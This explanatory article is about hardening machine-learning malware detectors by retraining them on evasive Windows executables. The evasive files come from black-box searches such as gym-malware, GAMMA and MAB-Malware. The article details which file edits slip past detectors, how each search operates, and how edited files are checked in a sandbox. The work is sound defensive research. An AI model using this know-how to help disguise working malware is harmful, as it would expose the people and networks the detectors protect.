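# Retraining malware detectors on evasive files found by black-box search

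## Malware detectors, evasive files and the retraining loop

Retraining on evasive files is a way to harden malware detectors that use machine learning. The makers of a detector take malicious programs that it already recognises, edit them automatically until the detector labels them harmless, add the edited programs to the training data labelled as malicious, and train the detector again. Researchers call the general method adversarial training. It lets defenders find a detector's weak points before attackers do, without an analyst working through files by hand. But the retrained detector has weak points of its own, and a second search may find them as easily as the first search found the old ones.

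Older antivirus software compares each file with signatures, which are records of confirmed malware, so it misses malware that nobody has catalogued. Learned models can detect malware they weren't trained on, and antivirus engines such as Windows Defender and Avast use them (Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam, 2021, *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis*). Windows programs are the natural test case. The antivirus company Kaspersky counted 360,000 malicious files a day in 2020, over 90% of them Windows programs (cited in Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021, *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*).

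### What a Windows program file contains

Windows programs come as files in the Portable Executable (PE) format. According to Microsoft's specification, the format is called "portable" because it is not tied to one processor architecture. A PE file starts with a header left over from MS-DOS, the system that preceded Windows. The PE header follows and gives, among other things, the number of sections. Next is the "optional" header, which every program needs despite its name. It holds the address at which execution starts and pointers to tables such as the list of system functions that the program imports. A section table then gives the name, position, size and permissions of each section. The sections hold code, data and resources such as icons. Some files have extra bytes at the end that Windows never loads into memory.

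Many of these bytes can change without affecting what the program does, because the loader (the part of Windows that places a program in memory) follows the pointers and skips whatever they do not lead to. Demetrio, Coull and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial EXEmples*, note that a modern system uses only two fields of the old DOS header. The loader also accepts any section name. Sections must begin at multiples of a fixed alignment, so compilers fill the gaps between them with zeros that nothing reads. Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, observe that the parts of a PE file can be in almost any order as long as the addresses that point to them are correct.

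Here, a file manipulation is an edit that exploits this slack and is meant to leave the program's behaviour unchanged. Some malware deliberately breaks the format's rules, so an edit that should be harmless can stop it from running.

### Two kinds of static detector

A static detector judges a file from its contents without running it, so it can stop a program before it executes. Dynamic analysis runs the file in an isolated machine and records what it does. This takes far more computing time, and some malware behaves differently when it detects that it is being observed. The weakness of static detection is that the file format allows bytes that do not affect the program's behaviour, and the detector measures those bytes too.

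Demetrio and colleagues write φ for the feature extraction step that turns a file z into a list of numbers, and f for the prediction function that turns those numbers into a score. The detector labels the file malicious if the score f(φ(z)) is at least the decision threshold θ.

Some detectors use features that experts chose in advance. One of these detectors comes with EMBER, a public benchmark used in many academic studies. In *EMBER*, Anderson and Roth (2018) extracted features from 1.1 million PE files and released the features instead of the files, because copyright prevents the sharing of most benign software. The features fall into eight groups: general file information, header fields, imported functions, exported functions, section properties, a count of each byte value, a joint count of byte values and local entropy (a measure of how random a stretch of the file looks), and statistics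 on readable strings. Names of functions and sections are not numbers, so a hash function assigns them to a fixed number of slots. Each file becomes a vector of 2,351 numbers. The classifier is a set of 100 gradient-boosted decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no tests on the features. Training adds the trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects the errors of those before it.

A second edition, EMBER 2018, has 2,381 features and a deliberately harder selection of files. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) still uses its classifier as the detector to evade. The successor dataset, *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), covers 3.2 million files in six formats and widens the feature vector to 2,568 numbers. The additions include DOS header entries, details of code signatures, and 88 features that record errors and warnings during parsing.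 Some manipulations that only shift byte counts in the 2018 features therefore change specific features in the newer set, which in principle gives retraining more information to learn from.

Joyce and colleagues also collected 6,315 malicious files that roughly 70 antivirus products all missed at first. They scored their classifier by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every malicious file ranks above every benign one. The classifier scored 0.997 on the ordinary test set and 0.572 on the missed files. Malicious files made up a much smaller share of the second test, which by itself lowers the score. That cannot be the main cause of the drop, because the classifier scored 0.899 on a third test where the malicious share was even smaller. The third test combined the same benign files with 2,709 malicious files from families absent from the training data. Evasive malware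 is therefore hard for these models even when no automated search has produced it.

MalConv, the network of Raff and colleagues, reads up to about two million raw bytes of a file instead of using hand-made features. It first replaces each byte with a short learned vector, because bytes with close numeric values, such as 65 and 66, are not similar in any useful sense. It then slides 128 filters along the file in steps of 500 bytes and keeps only each filter's strongest response anywhere in the file. A final layer turns those 128 values into a score. Raff and colleagues chose this design because the contents of a PE file can move around, and a pattern should count wherever it appears. The design also helps attackers, because added bytes can sit almost anywhere if they trigger stronger responses than the original program does, as Demetrio and colleagues suggest, following earlier work.

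Anderson and Roth trained both kinds of detector on the same files. With fewer than 0.1% of benign files flagged, the trees caught 93.0% of the malware and MalConv caught 92.2%. Training time differed far more. The trees took three hours, after twenty hours of feature extraction on a laptop, while MalConv took ten days on two graphics processors. This difference matters a lot to anyone who plans to retrain repeatedly. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) traces later research on raw-byte detectors, from MalConv to transformers, the architecture behind large language models.

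### The threshold and the false positive rate

At a given threshold θ, a detector's true positive rate is the share of malicious files it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of benign files it flags. Raising θ lowers both rates.

Vendors keep the false positive rate very low because benign files are so common. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*, cite a ratio of about 80 benign files to each malicious one on a network. At that ratio, a network with 100 malicious files has 8,000 benign ones. A false positive rate of 1% would then produce 80 false alarms, nearly one for each malicious file, and a rate of 0.1% would produce eight. Nguyen and colleagues put the limit for production systems at 0.1%, and preferably at 0.001% or less. Vendors also have commercial reasons to avoid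 false positives, which *Security* (2018) describes as extremely costly to them and as a source of more bad press than missed malware.

Raising the detection threshold θ to reduce false positives lets more malware through. Anderson and Roth's trees caught 98.2% of malicious files at a false positive rate just under 1%, but only 93.0% once θ rose to 0.871 to bring that rate below 0.1%. A high threshold also makes evasion easier, as Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*. An edited file only has to score below θ, so with θ at 0.871 it can still look rather suspicious and get through. The detector in that paper's experiments ran at a false positive rate of about 1%, so the evasion rates are probably lower than they would be at the higher threshold of a deployed product.

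A retrained model distributes its scores differently, so it also needs a new threshold θ. With the old one, the model may appear more robust only because it flags more files of every kind. Nguyen and colleagues show that researchers commonly choose θ using the test data, which requires information that isn't available in deployment, and that the resulting detection rates can be off by a relative 35% or more. The sound procedure is to set θ on separate validation data.

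### Counting evasions

An evasive file is an edited malicious file that the detector labels benign although it caught the original. The evasion rate is then

evasion rate = (detected files for which the search finds an evasive version within its budget) ÷ (malicious files detected before any editing)

Suppose a detector catches 180 of 200 malicious files, and a search finds evasive versions of 36 of the 180. The evasion rate is 36/180, or 20%. Dividing by all 200 files gives 18%. Counting the 20 files the detector missed from the start as evasions too gives 56/200, or 28%. Now suppose retraining raises the number of originals caught to 190, and the search still succeeds on 36. The evasion rate falls to 36/190, or 18.9%, even though the search succeeds on as many files as before.

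Anderson and colleagues use the definition above and skip files that the detector already misses. They also report the yield of the search, which is the number of evasive files found divided by the number of edits made. Their ransomware run produced 1,543 evasive files from 50,000 edits, a yield of 3.1%, while the evasion rate on 200 ransomware files held back for testing was 12%. The yield helps in estimating the effort needed to harvest evasive files, and the evasion rate in judging how exposed the detector is. Both depend on the budget, which in that experiment allowed ten edits per file.

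The search also depends on what the detector returns. A label-only detector returns "malicious" or "benign", while a score-giving detector returns f(φ(z)) itself. If an edit lowers a file's score from 0.99 to 0.93, the search can build on that edit, but a label-only detector would return "malicious" both times. Anderson and colleagues reserve "black box" for label-only access, whereas Demetrio and colleagues apply it to any attack that only observes outputs, which is also the sense of "black-box search" here. A defender owns the detector and can always read the score, but may restrict the search to labels to imitate an outsider.

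### The objective, and why search replaces gradients

Adversarial training has a compact mathematical statement. Demetrio and colleagues write a manipulation as h(z, t), a function that takes a program z and a setting t and returns a program with different bytes and the same behaviour. Let T be the set of permitted settings, including "no edit", let w be the detector's adjustable parameters, and let ℓ be the loss, the penalty that training attaches to a wrong answer. The worst that an attacker can do with a malicious file z is

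W(z; w) = max over t in T of ℓ(f(φ(h(z, t)); w), malicious)

and adversarial training looks for the parameters that achieve

min over w of [ sum over benign z of ℓ(f(φ(z); w), benign) + sum over malicious z of W(z; w) ]

In the min-max objective, the inner maximization is the attack and the outer minimization is the training. The maximization applies only to malicious files, because evasion means getting malware classified as benign.

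For images, gradients solve the inner problem reasonably well, because the gradient of the loss shows how to alter each pixel and the altered pixels are still an image. This does not work for programs. Ling and colleagues point out that the feature step φ is usually neither invertible nor differentiable, so a gradient attack on features produces a vector that may not match any program. The vector might combine a byte histogram, entropy and set of imports that no working file has together. An attacker can look for a real program with similar features, but the detector may well catch that program because its features are not identical to the vector.

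MalConv is a milder case because its first step turns each byte into a vector separately. Demetrio and colleagues give a toy example in which byte 0 has the vector (1, 2) and byte 1 has the vector (1, 5). A gradient step moves byte 0 to (1, 4.5), which doesn't correspond to any byte, so the attacker rounds it to byte 1. This works when the edited bytes can take any value, though rounding can undo part of the gain. Decision trees have no gradient to follow because their scores change in jumps.

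Search avoids these obstacles by working on the files themselves, repeatedly editing a program, submitting it to the detector and reading the answer. The result is a lower bound on W. If a search fails, some other permitted edit may still succeed, since the failure shows only that this procedure found nothing with this budget and these manipulations. Retraining on the results therefore minimises the loss on the edits that the search found, which can be well below the worst-case loss in the formula.

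### The loop

Let D₀ be the original training set and f₀ the detector trained on it. Round k of the loop, starting with k = 1, has five steps.

1. Search: run a black-box search against the current detector fₖ₋₁, starting from malicious files that it detects.
2. Check: run the evasive files in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records behaviour, and discard those that no longer work. The remainder is Hₖ, the files harvested in round k.
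3. Assemble: form the training set Dₖ = D₀ ∪ H₁ ∪ … ∪ Hₖ, with every harvested file labelled malicious.
4. Retrain: train fₖ on Dₖ and set a new threshold on validation data.
5. Attack again: measure the evasion rate of fₖ.

One-round retraining stops at f₁, while repeated retraining returns to the first step and harvests evasive files against each new detector. Anderson and colleagues did one round, with 100,000 files in D₀ and their 1,543 evasive ransomware files as H₁, about 1.5% of the enlarged set. They relied on the edits being safe and did not check every harvested file in a sandbox.

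The fifth step can be done in three ways. A defender can replay the files in H₁, which f₁ was trained on and should catch. A defender can also test f₁ on new files modified by a frozen attacker, as Anderson and colleagues did with their retrained model. A frozen attacker is an attack policy that was trained against f₀ and is no longer updated. Or a defender can run a fresh search that uses the outputs of f₁, as a real attacker can do the day after an update. A detector can do well on replayed files or against a frozen attacker and still be evaded by a fresh search as often as before.

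A defender considering the loop needs to know whether a fresh search against the retrained detector fails, or at least needs many more queries than before. The defender also needs to know how many queries, how much sandbox time and how many training runs the new model requires, and how many false alarms and lost detections retraining may cause.

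## How the search finds evasive files

The loop starts with a search that edits a file the detector catches until the detector labels it benign. The search needs a list of permitted edits, a rule for choosing the next edit, and a way to use the detector's answer. Edits can change header fields or the section table, add unused imports or other content, rewrite code, or pack the program, which means compressing or encrypting it so that it is restored when it runs. The simplest rule picks edits at random and stops when the detector returns "benign". Ling and colleagues describe a hill-climbing search that keeps an edit only if the detector's benign probability rises, so it needs the detector's scores, and it stalls when no single edit raises that probability.

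Reinforcement learning, genetic search and bandit search are more elaborate and differ mainly in what they carry over from one edit or file to the next.

### Reinforcement learning: gym-malware

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and reward. Anderson and colleagues built a training environment called gym-malware, presented it in a 2017 white paper and used it for the 2018 experiments. Each game starts with one malicious file. At every turn, the agent receives a description of the file and picks an edit. The environment applies the edit, submits the result to the detector and gives a reward of 10 if the detector labels the file benign or 0 if it labels it malicious. The game ends when the file evades the detector or after ten edits.

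The description, or state, is a vector of 2,350 numbers that captures much the same information as EMBER's features. It doesn't have to match the features that the detector uses, but it did in the experiments, and Anderson and colleagues expected this to make their results better than an outsider could achieve. The agent has a few dozen actions, most of them partly random. For instance, it can choose to rename a section, but the environment randomly picks the new name from a list of names found in benign files. If every possible name and block of content were a separate action, there would be far too many actions to learn from.

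The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of the present and future rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

R_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

A neural network learns a policy and a Q-function from this. The policy gives the probability of each edit in each state, and the Q-function estimates the expected return from each edit in each state. Researchers call this design actor-critic, with the policy as the actor and the Q-function as the critic. The agent also stores past games and learns from them repeatedly. During training, it picks edits at random, with probability proportional to their estimated value, so it tries promising edits more often but still tries the others.

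Suppose γ is 0.9 and a file evades the detector after its third edit. The third edit has a return of 10, the second 9 and the first 8.1. All three gain credit, even if the third alone would have been enough. Working out which action earned a late reward is called the credit assignment problem, and it is one reason for the ten-edit limit. Anderson and colleagues also found that longer games encouraged the agent to repeat the same edit. Such files may evade the detector, but the repetition is a recognisable sign of the tool that made them.

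Four agents each trained on a different collection of malware, with a budget of 50,000 edits per agent. The target detector was a set of boosted decision trees. Each agent was then tested on 200 files that neither it nor the detector had seen, and its results were compared with those of edits chosen at random from the same list.

| Malware collection | Evasive files found in training | Evasion rate, agent | Evasion rate, random edits | Median edits per evasion, agent / random |
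|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusShare (mixed malware) | 2,085 | 24% | 23% | 2 / 2 |
| Ransomware | 1,543 | 12% | 9% | 1 / 1.5 |
| Virut | 619 | 10% | 9% | 4 / 5.5 |
| BrowseFox (adware) | 2,444 | 19% | 18% | 1.5 / 2.5 |

The agent barely beat random edits. On 200 files, a difference of one percentage point is two files at most. Even the three-point difference on ransomware is about one standard error, if the two tests are treated as independent samples, so it could easily be due to chance. The agent needed fewer edits in three of the four collections (last column), which is better evidence that it learned.

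A defender who only wants training data could therefore have got almost as much of it from random edits, without training an agent. Nor can a search be judged by its evasion rate without a random baseline for comparison. Unlike random editing, training an agent produces a policy that can serve as a frozen attacker. But if that policy is no stronger than chance, a detector's resistance to it shows little more than resistance to random edits.

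The problem seems to lie more in gym-malware's design than in reinforcement learning itself. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* describes two later tools whose agents learn by proximal policy optimisation, a method that limits how far each update can change the policy. One, AMG, reached an evasion rate of 53.84% against the EMBER classifier in its developers' tests. The developers of the other, MalwareTotal, claim 98.67%. AMG's agent reached only 11.41% against MalConv, so much of what it had learned was specific to one detector. *REPLICANT* (2026) continues the work on learned policies, for hardening as well as evasion.

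### Genetic search: GAMMA

A genetic search keeps a group of candidate solutions, discards the worse ones and recombines the better ones. *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to PE files under the name GAMMA. GAMMA only adds content copied from benign programs, either at the end of the file or in new sections. The edited program never executes this content, so GAMMA doesn't need the sandbox run that some earlier genetic searches needed after every edit.

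Suppose the defender has collected k pieces of benign content. A candidate is then a list t = (t₁, …, tₖ) of numbers between 0 and 1, where tᵢ is the fraction of piece i to add. With cᵢ for the size of piece i, and the notation used earlier for the detector and the manipulation, GAMMA looks for the t that minimises

F(t) = f(φ(h(z, t))) + λ·(c₁t₁ + … + cₖtₖ)

within a fixed number of queries. The first term is the detector's score for the edited file. The second is a penalty that grows with the amount of added content, and λ sets how heavily it counts.

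In an invented example, one candidate adds 100,000 bytes and scores 0.90, while a second adds 400,000 bytes and scores 0.40. If λ adds 0.1 to F for every 100,000 bytes, F is 0.90 + 0.10 = 1.00 for the first and 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80 for the second, so the search ranks the larger file first. If λ is ten times higher, the values are 1.90 and 4.40, and the search ranks the smaller file first, although the detector would almost certainly catch it.

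The search runs as follows.

1. Start: create N candidates at random and query the detector once for each.
2. Selection: from the present generation and the one before it, keep the N candidates with the lowest F.
3. Crossover: take pairs of survivors at random, and build each new candidate from the first j numbers of one parent and the remaining numbers of the other, with j also random.
4. Mutation: change a few of the numbers at random.
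5. Query the detector for each new candidate and return to selection, until the budget runs out or F stops falling.

If the parents are (0.4, 0, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0.7, 0, 0.2) and j is 2, crossover gives (0.4, 0, 0, 0.2). The child combines content that helped in two candidates. Mutation brings in values that neither parent had.

The same procedure works when the detector returns only labels. The score term is then 0 for a candidate labelled benign and infinite for one labelled malicious, so selection discards every candidate the detector catches. Once a candidate is labelled benign, the search can improve only its size, so it reduces the added content for as long as the label stays benign.

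Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues tested GAMMA on 500 malicious files with a population of ten candidates. Against EMBER's decision trees, they allowed 500 queries per file and added content in new sections. With the weakest size penalty, the trees detected 14% of the files, and the average addition was 1,227 kilobytes. With the strongest penalty, the trees detected 57%, and the average addition was 356 kilobytes. The undetected files include some that the trees would have missed unedited, but only a small share, because the trees caught 95% of unedited malware at the threshold used. The trees also flagged 3.9% of benign files at that threshold, far more than vendors accept, which if anything made evasion harder.

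Hiding the scores from the search made little difference to detection. At an intermediate penalty and 500 queries, the trees detected 22% of the files when the search could read scores and 21% when it saw only labels. Scores mainly helped the search add less content, 643 kilobytes instead of 830. Demetrio and colleagues attribute the similar detection rates to the added content, which resembles benign programs so closely that enough of it will usually change the label even without scores to guide the search. Random bytes of similar length had little effect.

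Other genetic searches evolve the sequence of edits instead of the amount of content. *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (Louthánová, Kozák and colleagues, 2023) describes two of them, AIMED and MDEA. MDEA also retrains the detector on the evasive files it finds.

### Bandit search: MAB-Malware

*MAB-Malware* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2022) criticises gym-malware for using an agent that chooses each edit according to the file's current state. The number of states the agent has to learn about grows exponentially with the number of edits, and Song and colleagues think this effort is mostly wasted. A detector may flag a file because of one particular trait, and until an edit changes that trait, other edits make no difference. Song and colleagues therefore treat every file that the detector still catches as being in the same state. An earlier version of the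 paper, *MAB-MALWARE* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020), adds that usually only one or two of the edits matter, and that most edits produce the same file in any order, though order does matter for some, such as adding several sections.

With a single state, the task becomes a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown odds has to divide a limited number of pulls between trying unfamiliar machines and returning to those that have paid out. In MAB-Malware, an arm is an action together with its content. A generic arm performs an action with content drawn at random from benign files. When that content helps a file evade the detector, the search creates a specific arm that repeats the action with the same content. Gym-malware has no equivalent, so it has to find useful content again by chance for each new file.

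The search represents uncertainty about each arm's success rate with a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1. Beta(α, β) has the mean α/(α + β), and it narrows as the two counts grow. Every arm starts at Beta(1, 1), under which all success rates are equally likely. To choose an edit, the search draws one random number from each arm's distribution and uses the arm with the highest draw. Under this rule, called Thompson sampling, the search sometimes tries arms with few trials, because their wide distributions can produce high draws, but it rarely picks arms with a long record of failure.

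If the file is still detected after an edit, the search adds 1 to the β of that edit's arm. If the file evades detection, the search works out which edits were essential, then adds 1 to the α of each of their arms.

Here is one round with three arms and invented counts.

| Arm | Counts at the start | Mean | First draw | Second draw | Counts at the end | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Beta(4, 16) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.17 | Beta(4, 16) | 0.20 |
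| B | Beta(3, 5) | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.46 | Beta(4, 5) | 0.44 |
| C | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.29 | Beta(1, 2) | 0.33 |

C has the highest first draw, so the search applies its edit. The detector still flags the file, and C moves to Beta(1, 2). B has the highest second draw, so the search adds B's edit too, and the detector returns "benign". The file still passes without C's edit, so that edit was redundant. The detector flags the file again if B's edit is removed, so B's edit was essential and B moves to Beta(4, 5). If B is a generic arm, its content also becomes a new specific arm at Beta(1, 1). If B is already a specific arm, the generic arm it came from also gains a success.

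If the search had rewarded every edit on the file, as gym-malware does, C would have finished at Beta(2, 2) with a mean of 0.50, and the search would have kept wasting attempts on it. The scheme is still not perfectly fair to an edit that works only in combination with a later one, because it records a failure for that edit before it records a success.

MAB-Malware's action minimizer removes each edit in turn and runs the detector on the result. If the file still evades detection, the minimizer discards the edit. Otherwise, it tries smaller substitutes that alter only some of the same features and keeps the first one that works. A defender can tell from the remaining edits what the detector was relying on. For both EMBER and MalConv, these edits nearly always added content, which shifts the file's byte statistics. Edits of a few bytes had almost no effect on either detector.

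Song and colleagues compared the tools on 5,000 malicious files, with labels only and up to 60 attempts per file, and averaged five runs.

| Search | Evasion rate, MalConv | Evasion rate, EMBER |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from gym-malware's edits | 28.8% | 12.1% |
| Gym-malware agent | 27.1% | 12.3% |
| GAMMA, labels only | 63.6% | 50.0% |
| MAB-Malware | 97.72% | 74.4% |

In the first two rows, the agent did no better than chance, as Anderson and colleagues had found with far fewer files. The lower rows are harder to interpret because the tools have different lists of edits. Song and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which every search used MAB-Malware's list. The bandit still clearly beat random choice, while a tree search, which plans sequences of edits state by state, did hardly any better than random choice. So at least part of the bandit's lead comes from how it chooses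 edits and reuses content.

The size of MAB-Malware's lead over GAMMA is uncertain. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* reports that MalwareTotal's developers ran both tools against EMBER for comparable lengths of time and measured 76.52% for MAB-Malware and 74.26% for GAMMA, a gap of two points instead of 24. A cap of 60 attempts favors a search that learns from one file to the next over one that starts afresh with every file. In both comparisons, the winning tool was entered by its own developers. The bandit search is still in use, and *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) uses it to simulate an attacker who adapts to the detector.

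### Choosing a search for training data

All three tools can work from the detector's labels alone, so they differ little in the access they need. If a defender also has the detector's scores, GAMMA benefits most from them, by producing smaller files. The 2020 version of the bandit paper found that GAMMA did about as well with scores as without them, and sometimes worse.

The methods differ much more in when they query the detector. Gym-malware makes its queries in advance, 50,000 in the original experiments, and then needs at most ten per file. (Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues put the training at roughly 1,600 queries, but it allowed 50,000 edits with a detector label after each. Their figure may be a confusion with the 1,673 evasive files that the four agents found on average.) GAMMA has no training phase and runs a full search for every file, with limits of 10 to 510 queries in its tests.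 MAB-Malware falls in between. It allows 60 attempts per file, plus the minimizer's checks, and its arms improve as it works through a collection. When the detector changes, a gym-malware agent has to be trained again and the bandit's counts are out of date, but GAMMA can start on the new detector immediately.

The evasion rate also depends on the query budget. In GAMMA's label-only test at the intermediate penalty, the tree-based detector caught 31% of the files after 30 queries and 21% after 500. For this reason, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) argue in *EXE-Bench* that researchers should test detectors against attacks of increasing strength rather than a single configuration.

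The searches also differ in how far past the threshold they push a file. The inner maximization of adversarial training looks for the edit with the highest loss, which for malware means the lowest score. Gym-malware and MAB-Malware both stop as soon as the label flips, so many of their files probably sit just below the threshold. With scores and a weak size penalty, GAMMA keeps lowering the score until its budget runs out, which is closer to the inner maximization. With labels only, GAMMA removes content after the first success, letting the score rise until the file barely passes.

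The same trade-off affects redundant edits. Gym-malware leaves them in, GAMMA trims added content through its size penalty, and MAB-Malware removes whatever edits it can. A trimmed file has fewer changes that could break the program, and training on it teaches the detector about the edit that mattered rather than redundant ones. But MAB-Malware's minimizer accepts any smaller edit that still evades the detector, so it may also move the file back towards the threshold. Song and colleagues did not retrain a detector on MAB-Malware's files, so their results do not show whether trimmed files make better training data.

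All three methods are weakest in the variety of their edits. GAMMA is designed to make only one category of edit. MAB-Malware can make more kinds, but nearly all its successes against the two machine-learning detectors came from added content, and its specific arms put identical content into many different files. A detector retrained on those files could learn to recognise the repeated blocks and remain just as vulnerable to others. Gym-malware's successes were also concentrated, with packing the most common successful edit in three of the four collections, both for the agent and for random choice. Yet when Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues tried the same common packer on the EMBER trees and MalConv, it pushed the scores of benign programs towards the malicious class and barely changed those of malware. An edit that helps files evade one detector can therefore make them look more suspicious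 to another, so defenders have good reason to run the search against their own model instead of using files found by searching against someone else's.

AIMED-RL, a reinforcement-learning tool that Louthánová and colleagues describe, penalises its agent to encourage more varied sequences of edits. Agents with the penalty also evaded detection more often than those without it. A search can also keep several evasive versions of each original. Anderson and colleagues cite a genetic search on PDF files by Xu and colleagues that turned 500 malicious documents into nearly 17,000 evasive ones, although so many variants of so few originals may have much in common. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* instead keeps at most one edited version of each original, so that files that are easy to disguise are not overrepresented. It runs five different generators on a large collection,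 leaving out gym-malware because its method and edits overlap with MAB-Malware's.

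## Checking that an evasive file still works

A black-box search stops when the detector labels the edited program benign, whether or not the program still runs. A program that no longer starts is harmless, and training on it teaches the detector about a file no attacker would use. The second step of the loop therefore checks that each file still works before adding it to the training set.

### Why a harmless edit can break a program

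An editing tool adds a section to a PE file by reading the headers, working out where everything is, inserting the new material and writing the file out with corrected sizes and addresses. This process depends on the headers describing the file accurately.

Malware may not follow the file format standard. The Windows loader tolerates some errors, for instance in section sizes, and Anderson and colleagues point out that malware can exploit this. A file with such errors still runs, but tools that follow the standard misread it, which gives the malware some protection against tampering. Anderson and colleagues suggest starting only from files that parse correctly. That avoids the problem, but the detector is then never retrained on edited versions of malformed malware.

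Files that follow the rules can break too. Anderson and colleagues give the example of PuTTY, a legitimate remote-login program whose code refers directly to its table of imported functions, so a tool that rebuilds the table also has to correct the code. Adding a section can be a problem as well, because it requires a 40-byte entry in the section table, which may not fit in the gap between the table and the first section.

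Some programs read their own file while they run. A program can compute a checksum of its own bytes and quit if the result has changed. Some installers keep data after the last section and find it by counting back from the end of the file. Extra bytes at the end can stop these programs from working, even though Windows never loads those bytes into memory.

### What ten files can establish

Anderson and colleagues had assumed that the files gym-malware produced were "functional by construction". When they ran a random sample of ten evasive files from the VirusShare collection in a virtual machine, eight worked properly.

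Testing ten files shows very little about how many of the evasive files still work. Eight of the ten worked, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 44% to 97%. If only half of all the evasive files worked, a sample of ten would still contain eight or more working files about 5% of the time. If 95% of them worked, a sample of ten would contain eight or fewer about 9% of the time. The agent's evasion rate on this collection was 24%. Counting only working files would reduce that rate to about 19% if the sample is representative, and to between 11% and 23% across the confidence interval. A check of 200 files with the same proportion of successes would have narrowed the interval to roughly 74% to 85%.

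### The sandbox comparison

A modified program can start normally and still fail to do what the original did, so a good check compares the behaviour of the two. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (Kozák, Jureček et al., 2023), which introduced the AMG tool, describes a procedure for doing this with Cuckoo, an open-source sandbox.

1. Run the original file three times and record its behaviour.
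2. Run the edited file three times in the same way, and reject it if it does not run.
3. Compare three kinds of record: the library functions that the program calls, the processes that it starts, and Cuckoo's "signatures", which are predefined patterns of behaviour such as access to system files.
4. Count a kind of record as matching if it agrees at least 95% with one of the original's runs.
5. Accept the edited file if at least two of the three kinds match, and discard it otherwise.

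If the original file makes 400 recorded calls and the edited file reproduces 384 of them, the agreement is 96%, which counts as a match. If it reproduces only 372, the agreement is 93%, which is too low to match, but the file can still pass the check based on its processes and signatures.

The check uses repeated runs and a tolerance because even an unedited program doesn't behave identically each time. Kozák and colleagues chose 95% so that unmodified files would reliably match themselves. Any defender can calibrate a sandbox the same way, by loosening the tolerance if unedited files fail. The published pseudocode is more lenient than the written description because it adds up matches over all three runs of the edited file. As printed, it would accept a file that matched on one kind of record in two runs.

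Kozák and colleagues applied the procedure to editing tools rather than to finished evasive files. They made one edit at a time to benign programs before any search began, which saves sandbox time later but leaves combinations of edits untested. Xu and colleagues used a sandbox during their PDF search to compare variants with the original, which took considerable computation. Testing only the harvested files is a compromise between these two approaches.

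*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* reports that one generator, Pesidious, returned the same output for different inputs 2,475 times and returned its input unchanged 502 times. An unchanged file would pass any sandbox comparison because it behaves like the original, but the simpler check of comparing the two files catches it.

### How often single edits break files

To test MAB-Malware, Song and colleagues selected 5,000 original files that more than 80% of the antivirus engines on VirusTotal, a public scanning service, labelled malicious and that showed malicious behaviour in the Cuckoo sandbox. They then made copies of 50 of these files with a single edit each, and compared each copy's behaviour with its original's. Of the copies made with MAB-Malware's edits, 217 of 225 (96%) still worked, compared with only 93 of 253 (37%) for gym-malware's edits.

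Kozák and colleagues tested four editing tools on 100 benign programs. The table combines their results with those of Song and colleagues, which appear in the "malware" columns and are based on 33 to 48 files per edit. A dash means there is no result.

| Edit | Gym-malware, benign | Gym-malware, malware | MAB-Malware, benign | MAB-Malware, malware | Pesidious, benign | AMG, benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
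| Add content at end of file | 100% | 94% | 100% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Fill unused space in a section | 8% | 23% | 99% | 98% | – | 99% |
| Add a section | 4% | 23% | 75% | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Rename a section | 89% | 23% | 99% | 98% | 89% | 100% |
| Change header checksum | 89% | 19% | 100% | 97% | – | 100% |
| Add an import | 20% | – | – | – | 42% | 66% |
| Pack the program | 73% | – | – | – | – | – |

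Each team rated its own editor highest, but Kozák and colleagues also found that most files edited by MAB-Malware still worked, which is independent support for that tool. Both teams blame gym-malware's failures on the software library it uses, which makes unnecessary changes when it rewrites a file. The malware results fit this explanation. Three different section edits each left exactly 11 of 47 files working, which suggests that the rewriting did the damage regardless of the edit. Adding bytes at the end of a file requires no rewriting, and the file nearly always still worked afterward.

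The two tests gave very different results for some of gym-malware's edits, such as renaming a section. Ordinary Windows programs may be more likely than malware to still work after rewriting, but that can't explain why adding a section failed more often on the benign files. For packing, the 73% is close to the eight in ten that Anderson and colleagues found, and packing was the most common successful edit in the VirusShare collection they sampled from.

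The content GAMMA adds is harmless because the program never executes it, but adding a section also requires changing the section table. In the benign tests, even the two best editors broke 2% and 15% of files when they added a section.

These rates are for single edits. If each edit independently left 96% of files working, two edits would leave about 92% and five would leave about 82%. The loss would be smaller if the same fragile files failed under every edit. The loss could be larger among evasive files than among edited files in general, because a search that uses only the detector's output will keep an edit that damages the program if it also lowers the program's score.

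### Two ways a sandbox can be wrong

A sandbox test can reject a file that works. Some malware hides its harmful behaviour when it detects a sandbox, and some waits for a date, a user's action or a reply from a server. Suppose a working file shows its harmful behaviour in 60% of runs. A single run would miss it 40% of the time, but three runs would all miss it only about 6% of the time (0.4³) if their outcomes are independent. Extra runs don't help if the malware detects the sandbox every time.

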